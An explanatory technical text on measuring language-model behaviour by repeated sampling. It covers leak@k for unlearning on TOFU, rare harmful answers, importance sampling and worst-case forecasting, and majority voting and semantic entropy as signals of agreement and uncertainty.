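Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Each answer gets a score S from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full leak), and leak@k is the expected highest score among k draws:

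leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

If every score is either 0 or 1, this is pass@k with leaks in place of successes. For graded scores, the estimator averages the highest score over every possible group of k answers out of the n drawn. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest and s₀ = 0:

leak@k ≈ Σ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) × (1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k)), for j from 1 to n

Suppose four answers score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and k is 2. The highest scores in the six possible pairs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.7, and the formula gives the same result. An evaluator could also draw just k answers and take the highest score. That estimate is also right on average, but it varies more between tests.

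Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question on TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 fictional authors. Developers train a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 20, who are the subject of 400 questions. A second model judged whether each answer implied the reference answer. The table gives leak@k at temperature 1 with no top-p cutoff.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
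| Original, trained on all authors | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

NPO, a common unlearning method, makes the unwanted answers less probable than in the original model. On average, its leakage hardly depended on the decoding method, with 19.0% of greedy answers and 20.5% of sampled ones leaking. But sampling raised leakage from 0% to 10.7% on the 81% of questions with clean greedy answers, and lowered it from 100% to 62.4% on the other 19%.

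The leaks were also unevenly spread across questions. With a leak@128 of 0.745, about a quarter of all questions would still show no leak after 128 draws. If every question with a clean greedy answer had leaked in 10.7% of draws, nearly all of them would have leaked at least once by then. Some of these questions must therefore have leaked much more often than 10.7% of the time, despite their clean greedy answers.

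A single unlikely token can start a leak. In a test on news articles, the model was supposed to have forgotten a driving-test fee of £45.50. Averaged over only two leaking answers, the probability of the correct token was 18% for the "4" after the pound sign and 86% for the last digit. Greedy decoding misses such a leak whenever another token is more likely at the first step.

### Why a model that never saw the facts also "leaks"

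The retrained model in the last row of the table never saw the 20 authors, so it has no memorized facts about them to leak. Yet its score rises from 0.169 for one draw to 0.622 for 128, most of the way to NPO's 0.745. Without this control, an evaluator might take all of NPO's 0.745 as evidence of remembered facts.

Some of the matches are lucky guesses. Many TOFU questions are about something like an author's genre, which has only a few plausible answers. A model with a 1 in 50 chance of guessing the right genre on each draw has about a 92% chance of naming it at least once in 128 draws. On the news benchmark, a model retrained without the relevant article was asked which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and gave the right answer, 669, in at least one of 64 draws.

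A lenient judge can produce matches too. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge a larger TOFU model that had never seen the facts, and GPT-4o still counted leaks on 23.75% of direct questions. One question was about how Baku had inspired an invented writer. The reference answer included the city's rich culture, history and bustling life, and the model's answer included its rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere. The judge's instructions defined a leak as specific information that nobody could guess from the question, but the model's description would fit almost any writer's home city.

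Evaluators should therefore compare an unlearned model with a retrained one at the same number of draws, k. The model unlearned with NPO scored 0.037 above the retrained control at one draw and 0.123 above it at 128. The original model scored 0.119 and 0.264 above the control. By this rough measure, NPO left about a third of the excess leakage at one draw and nearly half at 128.

A score far below the control isn't necessarily better. RULE-GradDiff repeatedly samples the model's own answers during training and trains it against those that leak. The resulting model almost never answers correctly about the 20 authors, although a model that had never heard of them would sometimes guess right. A low score can also come from a damaged model. On questions about dangerous biology, NPO's free-form answers showed no leakage because they were gibberish.

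Clean samples don't prove that the facts a model was trained to forget have gone from its weights. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that evaluators should check the model's outputs and also compare its internal representations with those of a retrained model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) measures leak@64 and also briefly retrains the model on the forgotten material to see how easily the facts return.

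### Top-p, temperature and the ranking of methods

On TOFU, top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. As the number of draws grew, leakage stayed almost constant at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.2, but rose clearly at temperature 0.2 with no top-p cut. A top-p of 0.2 removes every alternative whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 20%, so 128 draws will mostly repeat the greedy answer.

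A low temperature only makes competing tokens less likely, while top-p can remove them. An evaluator who samples at temperature 1 with a strict top-p may therefore believe that the test covers the tail when the samples barely differ from the greedy output. On the news benchmark, raising the temperature also increased leakage, but top-p had the larger effect.

Reisizadeh and colleagues compared eight models using both greedy decoding and single samples, and only one pair changed places in the ranking. The retrained control was slightly below BLUR-NPO under greedy decoding (8.3% against 9.5%) but above it with single samples (16.8% against 11.1%). Greedy results may therefore be good enough for choosing between unlearning methods, although they greatly understate how many questions will leak under repeated sampling.

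Rankings can also change with the number of draws. A method called LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO on one draw (0.049 against 0.109) but more over 128 (0.602 against 0.552).

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) calls greedy decoding stricter than sampling and better at highlighting failures. This is true of a single run when the leak is on the greedy path, because greedy decoding shows that leak every time and a single sample may not. For NPO, greedy decoding leaked on 19% of questions, and a single sample had a 62.4% chance of showing the leak on those questions. But greedy decoding missed every leak on the other 81%.

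### Harmful answers in 10,000 draws

Angell and colleagues made a similar comparison with 313 harmful requests, such as asking how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The requests contained no jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. For each request, five open models each gave one greedy answer and 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. A judge model scored the answers for harmfulness.

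| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in the number of draws as well as the decoding method. A single sampled answer would also have missed most failures that occur about once in a thousand draws, so the table doesn't show that greedy decoding is worse than one random draw. Scholten and colleagues compared the greedy answer with the average of 1,024 samples per request. For the individual requests they plotted, the samples were more toxic on average than the greedy answer in all three models they tested.

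The right-hand column also doesn't show how often the models fail. A request counts the same whether one of its 10,000 answers is harmful or 5,000 are. The column is very sensitive to judge errors. If the judge mislabelled one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, a request that never produced a harmful answer would have a 63% chance of being counted.

The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is usually more accurate than that. If its errors were spread evenly over the requests, an error rate above about two in 100,000 would alone have produced a result above 17.9%. But the judge might make more mistakes on another model's answers, and Angell and colleagues had no control like the retrained model to check this. Whether the model produced an answer by chance matters less here than it did for unlearning, because a harmful answer is harmful either way.

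### Estimating rare failures by importance sampling

Plain sampling is inefficient for very rare failures, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a second model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the difference between the models.

Let p(y) be the probability of answer y under the model being tested, and q(y) its probability under the second model. Let h(y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves the harmful probability unchanged:

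P(harmful) = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the second model, with each harmful answer weighted by p(y)/q(y). The evaluator draws k answers from q and calculates:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)] × h(yᵢ)

Suppose the tested model has two harmful answers, A with a probability of 0.08% and B with 0.02%, for a total of 0.1%. The second model gives A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time, so both have a weight of 0.002. A hundred draws from the second model will contain about 50 harmful answers, so the estimate will be about 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.1%. A hundred draws from the tested model would contain no harmful answers about 90% of the time.

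The method is unreliable if the second model rarely produces one of the harmful answers. Suppose it gives A almost 50% of the time but B only 0.01% of the time, so that A has a weight of 0.0016 and B has a weight of 2. Most tests of 100 draws will contain no B and give an estimate of about 0.08%, but roughly one test in 100 will contain a B and give about 2.1%. The average over many tests is still right, though nearly every test gives an estimate that is too low. If the second model never produces B, the average is too low as well.

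*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main difficulty in applying the method to language models. An answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens, so small differences compound. If each of 200 tokens were 5% more likely under one model than the other, the weight would change by a factor of about 17,000.

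Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a harmful answer's probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. They also used it to estimate how often models flatter users or invent facts. The reduction in samples was largest for the rarest failures.

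They could check the method only against 10,000 plain samples per request, in which a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear once on average. They also excluded from the comparison any request for which plain sampling found no failures. Their smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, therefore have no independent check. Yang and colleagues tested their version on events with reliable reference values, some as rare as one in a billion. For the simplest events with probabilities below one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. However, the models were small, and the events were easier to define than harm.

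Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, got less accurate results from Angell and colleagues' method. With 1,024 samples, the method's estimates for Llama-3.1-8B were off by 31% to 129% in three categories of harm. The second model may have been poorly tuned in this test, since in one category it gave harmful answers in 2.3% of draws, slightly less often than the original model.

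Liu and colleagues propose sampling only from the original model. Their method pauses partway through generating a set of answers, copies the beginnings that seem more likely to lead to the behaviour, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to compensate. Its errors in the same categories were 14% to 26%. It is also more reliable if the evaluator later widens the definition of harm, because a second model chosen for the old definition may rarely produce the newly included answers. Reusing that model's samples can then give an estimate that is far too low.

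Both methods depend on the judge, and a model could produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't recognise. Importance sampling as Angell and colleagues use it also requires the model's weights, so outside evaluators of a hosted model usually have to rely on plain sampling.

### From one wording to unseen prompts

An accurate probability of harm for one prompt may not hold when the same request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested model. The estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

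The highest of 25 estimates will be high partly because of sampling noise, so Angell and colleagues checked it with new samples. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. A failure that is rare under one wording can be common under another.

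Developers can't test every prompt that users will send, so Jones and colleagues forecast the worst cases from a smaller set. They measure each test prompt's probability of producing the behaviour and look at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the following relationship is close to a straight line when n is large:

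−log(−log Q(n)) ≈ c + d × log n

The forecast comes from fitting this line to the ten highest values in the test set and extending it to larger n. Suppose one prompt in 10 causes the failure with a probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 100 with a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved as n grew tenfold. If this continues, one prompt in 1,000 will exceed 10⁻², one in 10,000 will exceed 10⁻¹, and one in 100,000 will exceed 10^(−0.5), or about 32%. The forecast can therefore predict a prompt that often causes the failure even when no tested prompt does.

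Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of their forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of their tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling every prompt many times would have taken too much computation. A smaller test with repeated sampling also gave accurate forecasts. But they never forecast for more than a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. They also assumed that future prompts would resemble the tested ones, and people trying to misuse a model may change their prompts when the first ones fail.

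Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed sentence with importance-sampling estimates, which cover all harmful answers. They used these estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded prompts to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. This was an easier test than forecasting for new users. The split was random, so rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both groups, and the second group was only about twice as large as the first.

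### Do failures this rare matter?

A failure in one of 10,000 answers is almost no help in diagnosing what a model typically does. If Olmo-3-7B refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000, its clean greedy answer accurately reflects its usual behaviour. Jones and colleagues raise a related concern that searching for prompts that trigger a failure can find behaviours too rare ever to occur in practice.

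The usual reply is that even rare failures add up when a model is used heavily, as in the earlier calculation with a million queries a day. Liu and colleagues cite 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer would produce 2,500 harmful answers a day.

The probabilities in these studies apply to particular prompts, so an evaluator also needs to know how often people send those prompts. Suppose one message in 100,000 makes a certain harmful request, and the model complies with one in 10,000 of those requests. Out of 2.5 billion messages, 25,000 would make the request, and two or three would get a harmful answer. That may be tolerable for an insulting joke but not for a private address that the model was supposed to forget, because a single leak exposes it.

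## What does it show when sampled answers agree or a majority vote changes the result?

Agreement between sampled answers shows that the model's distribution is concentrated on one answer, which may be right or wrong. If a majority vote over many samples changes the original answer, that answer was probably not the model's most common one. Voting can therefore help show whether a wrong answer is the model's most common one, but it can't show which answers are wrong.

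### How self-consistency works

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed voting instead of greedy decoding for reasoning problems. They gave the model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering, then sampled 40 responses to each question. A program extracted the final answer from each response, ignored the reasoning and returned the most frequent answer.

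In one of their examples, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question asks how far apart the stops were. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled response calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. The two responses reason differently, but both count as votes for 25.

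A majority vote ignores the reasoning and treats each final answer as a behaviour, whose probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the reasoning paths that lead to it. An answer's share of the votes estimates this probability, so the winning answer is an estimate of the model's most probable one. Greedy decoding follows only one path and can miss that answer, just as it missed the refusals split between "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". Searching for a more probable text can lower accuracy further. On AQuA, a set of mathematics questions, an older Google model scored 23.6% when beam search kept one partial text and 16.1% when it kept ten. A vote over ten samples scored 25.3%.

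On the school mathematics test GSM8K, replacing the greedy answer with a majority vote over sampled answers raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of a GPT-3 model from 60.1% to 78.0%. Both models are long out of date, but the gains mean that on at least 17.9% of the questions, the greedy answer was wrong and the most common sampled answer was right.

A vote can also miss the mode, especially if two answers are nearly tied. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give an upper limit on how often this happens. If the model has m possible answers, the two most common have probabilities p₁ and p₂, and b samples vote, then:

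P(the vote misses the mode) ≤ (m − 1) × (1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)ᵇ

The limit shrinks exponentially as b grows, but very slowly if p₁ and p₂ are close. If the model gives one answer 51% of the time and another 49%, a vote over 1,001 samples still returns the less common answer about 26% of the time.

### Two questions with 40% correct answers

Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 40% of the time. On the first question, it gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. On the second, it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time. The table shows how often the vote is right, with ties broken at random.

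| Number of votes | Six wrong answers at 10% each | One wrong answer at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 60% | 32% |
| 11 | 79% | 25% |
| 41 | 99% | 10% |

Voting nearly always gets the first question right and lowers accuracy on the second. An even less common answer can win if the errors are scattered widely enough. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) notes that an answer given 20% of the time wins if all the other answers differ from one another. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that an evaluator who records only whether each sample was right can't predict the result of a vote. Evaluations should therefore store the final answers too.

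In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B to each MATH-500 problem. Voting picked the right answer on 45% of the problems. The model solved 20% of the problems in more than half its attempts. On the other 25%, it was right in half its attempts or fewer, but the right answer still won because the errors were scattered. The right answer appeared at least once on 88% of the problems, so it lost the vote on 43%. Li and Long took nine samples per problem from two stronger models. A wrong answer won the vote on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost on 6.6% of all the problems.

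An evaluator can use this to classify a wrong answer. It was a minority outcome if a large vote removes it, and it is the model's most common answer if the vote returns it more often than a single sample does. The vote has to be large because a small one can also favor the second most common answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 35%, one wrong answer has 30%, and 35 others have 1% each. A vote over three samples returns the 30% answer about 33% of the time, but a large enough vote would almost never return it.

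A majority vote can remove every wrong answer and still hide a modal failure if the evaluator sorts answers only into "right" and "wrong". On the first question in the table, each wrong answer is rare, so the correct answer wins the vote, but 60% of samples are wrong, which makes "wrong" the more common category. Voting helps users only if the product uses it.

### Why voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

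*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question at least 64 times at temperature 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a 64-sample vote.

| Model | One sample, average accuracy | Vote over 64, average accuracy | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
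|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average because the losses were mostly small and some gains were large. When the most common answer is wrong, voting can lose at most the accuracy that single samples had, which is usually low. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on six questions and 55% of the time on four, for an average of 34%. If a wrong answer is the most common one on each of the first six, a vote over many samples gets those six wrong and the other four right. Voting then lowers accuracy on 60% of the questions but raises the average to 40%.

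The 56.6% and 65.7% figures are less surprising than they sound. Most questions had exactly 64 samples, so the 64-sample vote had only one possible outcome. Voting then counted as harmful whenever the winning answer was wrong and at least one sample was right. That will happen on most questions for any model that usually prefers a wrong answer but occasionally gives the right one. Llama-3-8B scored barely above the 25% expected from random guessing.

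### Why agreement didn't show when to vote

Bahuguna then tested whether agreement among a few samples could show which questions needed a full vote. For each question, Bahuguna drew eight samples and accepted the most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise took the full vote over 64 samples. This rule scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as using the full vote on every question.

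The rule's design partly explains this. If six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer. The rule therefore saved samples, using about 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama, but rarely changed the result. To improve accuracy, it would have had to distinguish correct majorities from incorrect ones, and agreement was a poor indicator of whether the majority was correct.

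| Share of samples that gave the most common answer | Qwen2.5-7B, most common answer correct | Llama-3-8B, most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to under 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Qwen was somewhat more accurate when its sampled answers agreed strongly, but it was still wrong almost half the time. Llama's accuracy seems to fall slightly at the highest level of agreement, but only 35 questions reached that level, so its true accuracy there could be anywhere from about 15% to 46%. Bahuguna leaves the failure of agreement to predict correctness as an open problem, but notes that on hard questions the models' distributions concentrate on a wrong answer. GPQA's writers made the wrong options plausible, which may encourage this.

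The probability of the final answer token was no better at showing which sample to trust. When Qwen's answer differed from the most common one in Bahuguna's new samples, the model still typically chose its letter with odds of more than 700 million to one over the next option. The reasoning it had already written had apparently settled the choice. A token probability near 100% at that point therefore doesn't show that the model would usually give the same answer if it started again.

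### Do wrong answers agree more when a model reasons?

Self-consistency works best when errors are scattered across different answers. Wang and colleagues expected mistaken reasoning paths to be less likely than correct ones to end at the same answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how reasoning affects this scatter. Qwen3 has a setting that turns its long reasoning on or off without changing the model's weights, so training and model size can't explain any difference between the two modes. Althoubi sampled eight answers per question from the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions on five benchmarks.

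The measure was the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn from the same question's samples are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then:

collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), over every wrong answer a

Suppose six of the eight answers are wrong, four giving 12 and two giving 15. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47. It would be 0 if all six differed and 1 if all six were the same. The table gives the average over questions with at least two wrong answers.

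| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (contest mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

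The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. Some of the increases could be due to chance, since only six of the ten confidence intervals exclude zero. Reasoning also changed which questions entered the average, because the model gave fewer wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions with at least two wrong answers in both settings. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions. The index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.124.

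Althoubi also reports that the 8B model gave 339 different answers across MATH-500 with reasoning on and 522 with it off. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers even if its mistakes are just as scattered.

### Why the cost to voting was small

Voting gained about a quarter of the possible improvement both across four models that reasoned and across four that didn't. On MATH-500, it raised the 8B model's accuracy from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on, and from 84.4% to 89.4% with it off. More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but the smaller gain with reasoning on isn't clear evidence of this, because there was less room to improve. Voting gained 1.6 of a possible 5.2 points (31%) with reasoning on, and 5.0 of a possible 15.6 (32%) with it off.

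Reasoning made errors harder to outvote, but it also left fewer questions on which this mattered. When most samples are right, the right answer wins the vote however the errors are scattered. Averaged over the ten comparisons, reasoning reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right from 36.9% to 13.6%.

Althoubi also looked only at questions on which some samples were right, but fewer than half. With reasoning on, the 8B model's vote was right on 6.7% of them, compared with 13.0% with reasoning off. For the 32B model, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Concentrated errors would produce this pattern, but there were too few of these questions to rule out chance.

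Althoubi tested seven ways of giving extra weight to more confident answers, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote, and the weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

Althoubi proposes concentrated errors as an explanation, which Bahuguna's study lacks. This can be only part of the explanation, because Bahuguna's models had no long reasoning to turn on. Even with reasoning off, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on GPQA matched 65% of the time, about twice the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options.

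### Agreement that comes from option order

On multiple-choice questions, some agreement may come from the order of the options. If a model tends to avoid option D, every sample of the same prompt shares that bias, and drawing more samples won't reveal it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this on 48 GPQA questions by drawing 50 answers with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two shuffled orders.

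| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote correct, original order | 50% | 46% |
| Vote correct, shuffled orders | 29% | 39% |
| Questions on which the same option won in every order | 35% | 56% |

For GPT-4.1 mini, changing only the order of the options changed which answer won on about two-thirds of the questions. Both models also chose D less often than expected, about 15% to 16% of the time, regardless of which answer was in that position.

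The drop in accuracy is less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap. The model's avoidance of D doesn't explain the drop. The correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters before the shuffle, so a fixed preference for some letters should have lowered accuracy about equally before and after it.

Option order probably isn't the main reason for Althoubi's results, because collisions also rose on the three mathematics benchmarks, which have no options. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can shuffle the options for each sample and count votes by the content of the chosen option. This measures average behaviour over many versions of the prompt, so if users always see one order, the evaluator also needs the result for that order.

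### When overriding the majority helps

Developers sometimes replace the majority answer when further evidence contradicts it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested this on 150 competition mathematics questions with three open reasoning models. They started with a majority vote over 16 responses, which was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method of choosing between them could have fixed fewer than half the errors.

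The researchers then collected eight more answers and replaced the result of the vote only if enough of the new answers agreed on a different one. The extra answers came from more reasoning by the same model, from programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran, or from another model.

More reasoning by the same model changed little. Replacing the original answer when at least five of eight new answers agreed on a different one improved accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and a threshold of seven or eight never replaced an answer. Repeated sampling from one distribution should produce this result, since the new answers tend to favour whatever won the first vote. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new answers repeated the error in 30.8% of cases, which suggests that the error was strongly modal. In 59.9% of cases, no answer reached five, so many wrong votes came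 from scattered distributions with only a weak mode.

Running programs helped more. With a threshold of six out of eight, they corrected 2.59 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no right votes wrong. With a threshold of five, they corrected 2.81 but made 0.67 right votes wrong. The benefit could have come from asking for a program, which changes the prompt, or from running it. In a separate test of one model, Ma and Zhang compared running the programs with asking the model to predict their output. At the threshold they examined, the real outputs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predicted outputs never replaced an answer. This suggests that running the programs caused the benefit, although only five questions had their answers replaced.

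Help from a stronger model could raise accuracy a lot, but then the weaker model's vote added nothing. The majority vote of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was right 69.6% of the time. Letting Qwen3-30B override that vote when five of its eight answers matched raised accuracy to 83.6%. A vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B answers alone scored 84.0%.

### Agreement as a measure of concentration

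Wang and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy rose together on GSM8K, and suggested using agreement to estimate how uncertain a model is. How well this works depends on the questions. In Althoubi's tests of the two Qwen3 models, right answers had more agreement than wrong ones in 92% to 96% of comparisons on MATH-500, but in only about 74% to 77% on GPQA, where chance would give 50%. Agreement works well when a model's most common answer is usually right and its errors are scattered, and less well when its errors also concentrate on the same wrong answer.

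A model's samples can also agree more without being more accurate. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three OpenAI models. On the same GPQA questions, the most common answer made up an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's samples and 82% of GPT-4.1 mini's. That answer was correct slightly less often for GPT-4.1 (48%) than for GPT-4.1 mini (52%). When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, their answer was wrong 48% of the time, though a few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys, which would inflate that figure.

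Agreement is more dependable for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stopped once the answers reached a consensus. The rule used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, and the share of wrong votes stayed at 60.3%. The early consensus predicted the result of the full vote, even though most votes were wrong. To check whether an agreed answer is correct, an evaluator needs information from outside the samples, such as an answer key or a program's output, especially for factual errors that every sample repeats. Counting votes also requires answers that a program can match exactly, so an evaluator must first group free-form answers by meaning.

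## What does semantic entropy add to counting answers?

Semantic entropy extends counting to free-form answers. An evaluator groups the answers that mean the same thing, then calculates one number for how widely the answers spread over the groups. A high number means that the model's answer changes in meaning from sample to sample. It doesn't measure which answer is right or how often an unwanted one occurs, so the group counts are usually more important for a diagnosis.

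### From wordings to meanings

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as more outcomes share the probability more evenly:

H = −Σ p × ln p, over every outcome

With the natural logarithm, ln, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

If each distinct text counts as a separate outcome, entropy mostly measures variety of wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would be two outcomes, although they give the same answer. In the painkiller example, suppose the correct advice comes in 1,000 equally likely wordings and each of the two bad answers has only one wording. The entropy is then about 5.6 nats over texts and 0.75 nats over the three meanings. If the model improved until it always gave the correct advice, the entropy over texts would rise to 6.9 nats, while the entropy over meanings would fall to zero.

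Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) set out the standard method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, building on a 2023 paper by three of the same researchers. They sample ten answers at temperature 1, with a top-p of 0.9 and only the 50 most likely tokens at each step. A second model then tests pairs of answers for entailment, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. Answers that entail each other go in the same group. The test has to include the question, because "Paris" is not a claim on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

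The program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group, in both directions. If none matches, the answer starts a new group. Ten answers need 9 of these two-way comparisons if they all have the same meaning, and 45 if they all have different meanings.

If the software reports token probabilities, the share of group c and the semantic entropy are:

P(c) = Σ p(s) over the sampled answers in c / Σ p(s) over all sampled answers

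SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c), over every group c

Here p(s) is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities instead of their product, which would make long answers count for very little. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this adjustment has little theoretical justification. Without token probabilities, the evaluator uses the number of answers in each group, n(c), out of M answers in total:

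P(c) ≈ n(c) / M

Suppose three answers have adjusted probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two mean the same. The first formula gives group shares of 80% and 20% and an entropy of 0.50 nats, while counting gives two-thirds and one-third, and 0.64 nats. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that the two versions produce nearly identical group shares on average over many questions. Counting is better for a diagnosis because a group's share of the draws directly estimates its behaviour probability. The adjusted probabilities don't, since they are no longer the chances of drawing particular answers.

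If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the count-based entropy is:

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

If all ten answers fall into one group, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0 nats, however different their wording.

### Detecting arbitrary errors

Farquhar and colleagues designed the score to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes name the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

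They tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. For every question, they also sampled one answer at temperature 0.1, and GPT-4 compared it with a reference answer. The task was to use the spread of answers at temperature 1 to predict whether this nearly greedy answer was wrong.

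The results use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 when every wrong answer scores higher than every right one. The table shows averages over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it solved examples and its other answers | 0.698 |
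| Entropy over texts | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict correct answers | 0.687 |

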